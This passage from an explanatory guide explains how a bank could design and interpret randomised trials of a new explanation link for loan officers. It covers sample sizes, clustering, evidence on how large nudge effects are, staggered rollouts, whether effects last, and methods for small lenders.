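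Finally, the bank should run the trial for a fixed period, say three months, and end it early only if it is causing harm. If it instead checks the results five times and stops at the first significant difference, its risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Technology companies start experiments with a small share of users and automatically stop those that are going badly. The bank could likewise start by giving the new screen to five officers for a week to find broken links.

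Before testing a change, an organisation should write down which result would lead it to adopt the change. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2022) followed up 73 trials of reworded messages by US city departments and found that the departments used the new version afterwards in only 27% of cases. Some of the new messages may not have worked, but a department that had agreed on a rule for adoption would have had to apply it to the result.

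### How many officers the trial needs

Suppose officers open 45% of explanations and the bank hopes to raise this to 55%. If every decision were independent of the others, the number needed in each arm (the officers with the new line, or those without it) would be:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

The opening rates are p₁ (45%) and p₂ (55%). The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning the bank accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure how much single decisions vary. The result is 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 388 decisions per arm.

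Decisions by the same officer are not independent, because some officers open nearly everything and others almost nothing. The intra-officer correlation is the share of the variation that comes from such lasting differences between officers. Suppose it is 0.2 and each officer contributes 50 decisions. The bank then has to multiply its sample by the design effect:

**Design effect = 1 + (decisions per officer − 1) × correlation = 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8**

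| Rise to detect | Independent decisions per arm | Decisions per arm after the design effect | Officers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 388 | 4,190 | 84 |
| 45% to 48% | 4,330 | 46,760 | 936 |

Running the trial for longer would barely reduce the number of officers the bank needs. Fifty decisions are little more than a day's work for each officer, but even with 2,400 decisions each, about three months' work, the bank would still need 78 officers per arm, because more data about the same people adds little information about how others would react.

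The longer period helps measure quality. If one case in 50 contains a planted error, each officer sees 48 planted errors in three months. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between catches by the same officer, a trial with 84 officers per arm could detect a rise in the catch rate from 65% to about 72%.

### What effect to expect

A rise of ten points is ambitious for a new line of text. Such a line is a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open and hardly alters the financial incentives. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all the eligible trials run by two US government nudge units, including unpublished ones.

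| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in the desired behaviour | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Rise relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. A small trial reaches significance only if its estimate is large, and trials without a significant result often go unpublished. The 2020 version of their paper, *RCTs to Scale*, which supplies the last two rows, also asked people to forecast the government results. The median guess was 4 points, though people who ran nudges professionally guessed 1.95.

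These trials mostly tested letters and emails to the public, so they are only a rough guide to how loan officers would respond. They also excluded changes to defaults, which tend to have larger effects. A rise of one to four percentage points seems a sensible assumption for a reworded link. Few banks have the 936 officers per arm needed to detect a rise of three points, but a rise that size could still be worth about $16,000 per 10,000 applications, from 300 more explanations opened at the earlier value of $53.30 each.

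A 2022 meta-analysis of nudges by Mertens and colleagues combined 447 published estimates and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would raise an opening rate of 45% to roughly 62%. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reduced the average to 0.04, which would raise the rate by less than two percentage points. Its estimate was zero for nudges that provide information, the category closest to a new line of text. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

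Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections behind the near-zero averages assume true effects are symmetrical around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. The published data cannot show whether researchers hid many negative results or whether few nudges backfire and a minority work very well. By the blog's own method, the positive results average 0.37, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60).

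The government trials are a better guide for planning because the units kept a record of every trial. Both sides of the dispute also accept that effects vary greatly between nudges, which is the best reason for a bank to test its own.

### When a staggered rollout is better

In a staggered rollout, or stepped-wedge trial, every team starts with the old screen, and teams switch to the new one in random order until all have it. The cancer trial worked this way, with two of its eight groups of clinics joining every four weeks.

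The design can mislead because results with the new line come mostly from later months. Suppose eight branches switch over five months, two at a time from the second month. The new line has no effect, but a publicity campaign raises the opening rate everywhere from 45% by two points a month. Averaged over the whole trial, the rate is 51% with the new line and 47% without it, so the line seems to add four points. Comparing branches within the same month avoids this error. In the third month, four branches have the line and four do not, and all eight have a rate of 49%.

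Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, therefore prefer an ordinary trial where one is feasible. If managers object to leaving some teams out, the bank can promise those teams the new screen afterwards if it works. Staggering the rollout makes sense if the bank can train only a couple of teams at a time, or if managers will not take part unless their teams get the change during the trial. Confidence that the change works is not a good reason to stagger it, because then nobody should have to wait.

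Staggering the change can also help when there are few teams and they differ a lot, because each team serves as its own comparison. But the analysis usually assumes that all teams would have followed the same trend without the change, which is hardest to defend in this situation. A bank with four very different branches, for example, may get a precise but wrong estimate of the change's effect.

### Reading the results

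| Opening rate | Decision quality | Most likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The change works | Adopt it if it stayed within the harm limits, then measure again |
| Rises | Does not move | Officers click without reading, or what they read does not help | Do not adopt it yet; check reading time and the explanation itself |
| Does not move | Rises | The change helped without an opening | Adopt it if a repeat confirms the result |
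| Does not move | Does not move | The change addressed the wrong cause, or the trial was too small | Look at the margin of error before giving up |

When both rise, the true effect is probably somewhat smaller than the measured one, because a result inflated by chance is more likely to pass the test. Kohavi and colleagues describe teams that rerun a successful experiment and take credit only for the second result.

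Managers are most likely to mistake a trial's result for success when openings rise but nothing else does. The bank should first check whether the trial could have detected a worthwhile change in quality. If the catch rate rose by 2 points, with a margin of error of plus or minus 7, the change might have helped a good deal or done harm. If the margin was only 2 points, any benefit is small and the extra openings have mostly taken up time.

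If the new line sends officers straight to the payslips, quality can rise even though they open the explanations no more often. Adding a target for openings would then spoil a change that already works.

When a change has no effect, watching people use the screen may show why. Austrian and colleagues told nurses in an alert that they could order flu vaccines without a doctor's signature, but the alert still appeared about 23 times per patient per day. The researchers looked more closely and found that nurses who dismissed the alert did not realise it would come straight back. Removing the "dismiss" button cut appearances to 8.4 per patient per day. This second change was not randomised, and the recorded vaccination rate was no higher afterwards (87.7%, against 90.8% during the trial).

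### Whether the effect lasts

People may open something because it is new. In this invented trial, the gain averages ten points over the first three months, but only three of those points last.

| Month | New line | Old screen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 45% | 18 points |
| 2 | 54% | 45% | 9 points |
| 3 | 49% | 46% | 3 points |
| 6 | 48% | 45% | 3 points |

The evidence on whether people respond less to prompts over time comes from medical alerts and is mixed. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) followed 178 physicians who received alerts about patients suitable for a clinical trial. Their response rate declined steadily, but was still between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found no such decline for six new reminders.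 However, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per appointment. The researchers did not vary the number of reminders at random, but the finding suggests that a bank could weaken a successful prompt by adding five more.

The cancer trial's effect lasted. In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that after 40 weeks, serious illness conversations took place at 13.5% of high-risk appointments, against 3.4% before the change. Fewer patients received cancer drugs in their last two weeks of life, but hospice use and deaths in hospital did not change. By week 17 every clinic had the new system, so the later months had no comparison group.

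A bank can avoid that gap by leaving a random group of officers on the old screen for six months and then measuring openings and quality again. If the change is a continuing effort, such as monthly feedback, the bank should expect to lose some of the benefit when it stops. In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, feedback to 29 practices cut antibiotic prescribing from 35.2% of visits to 23.0%, but the rate rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback ended.

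### What a small employer can do

A lender with six officers cannot put 84 in each arm, but it can compare how each officer works with the old and new screens. If the change requires little learning, such as moving the link, the software can choose a screen at random for each application. The officers' different habits then affect both screens equally, so the lender needs roughly the 388 decisions per arm given by the simple formula. Six officers who each handle 40 applications a day would reach that number in both arms in four days, though it makes sense to continue for several weeks until the novelty wears off. If what officers learn from one screen would affect how they use the other later that day, the lender can instead switch each officer between screens in randomly chosen weeks. The result applies only to those six officers, which is all the lender needs.

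Quality takes much longer to measure. With one planted error in every 50 cases, the six officers would need more than six months to see the about 330 planted errors per arm needed to detect a ten-point rise in the catch rate. It is quicker to have them spend a few afternoons reviewing old applications with known answers, half with each screen. Officers are more alert during a test, but this matters less here because it affects the results for both screens.

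Some changes, such as a new bonus, cannot be switched on and off. For these, the employer can record weekly figures for many months before and after the change and see whether they depart from the earlier trend. Morgan, Bettencourt and May (2021) used this method to evaluate a behaviour-change programme for outpatient antibiotics at 21 practices over three years. The method is weaker than a randomised trial because anything else that happened at the same time could explain a shift, as may have happened in the antibiotic pilot study described earlier.

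The employer can also ask its software supplier to run one trial across several customers, which may be the only way for small firms to reach 84 officers per arm. If no such trial is possible, the employer can adopt cheap, easily reversed changes, such as a clearer label, and watch for harm. It should not block decisions or tie pay to overrides on a hunch.
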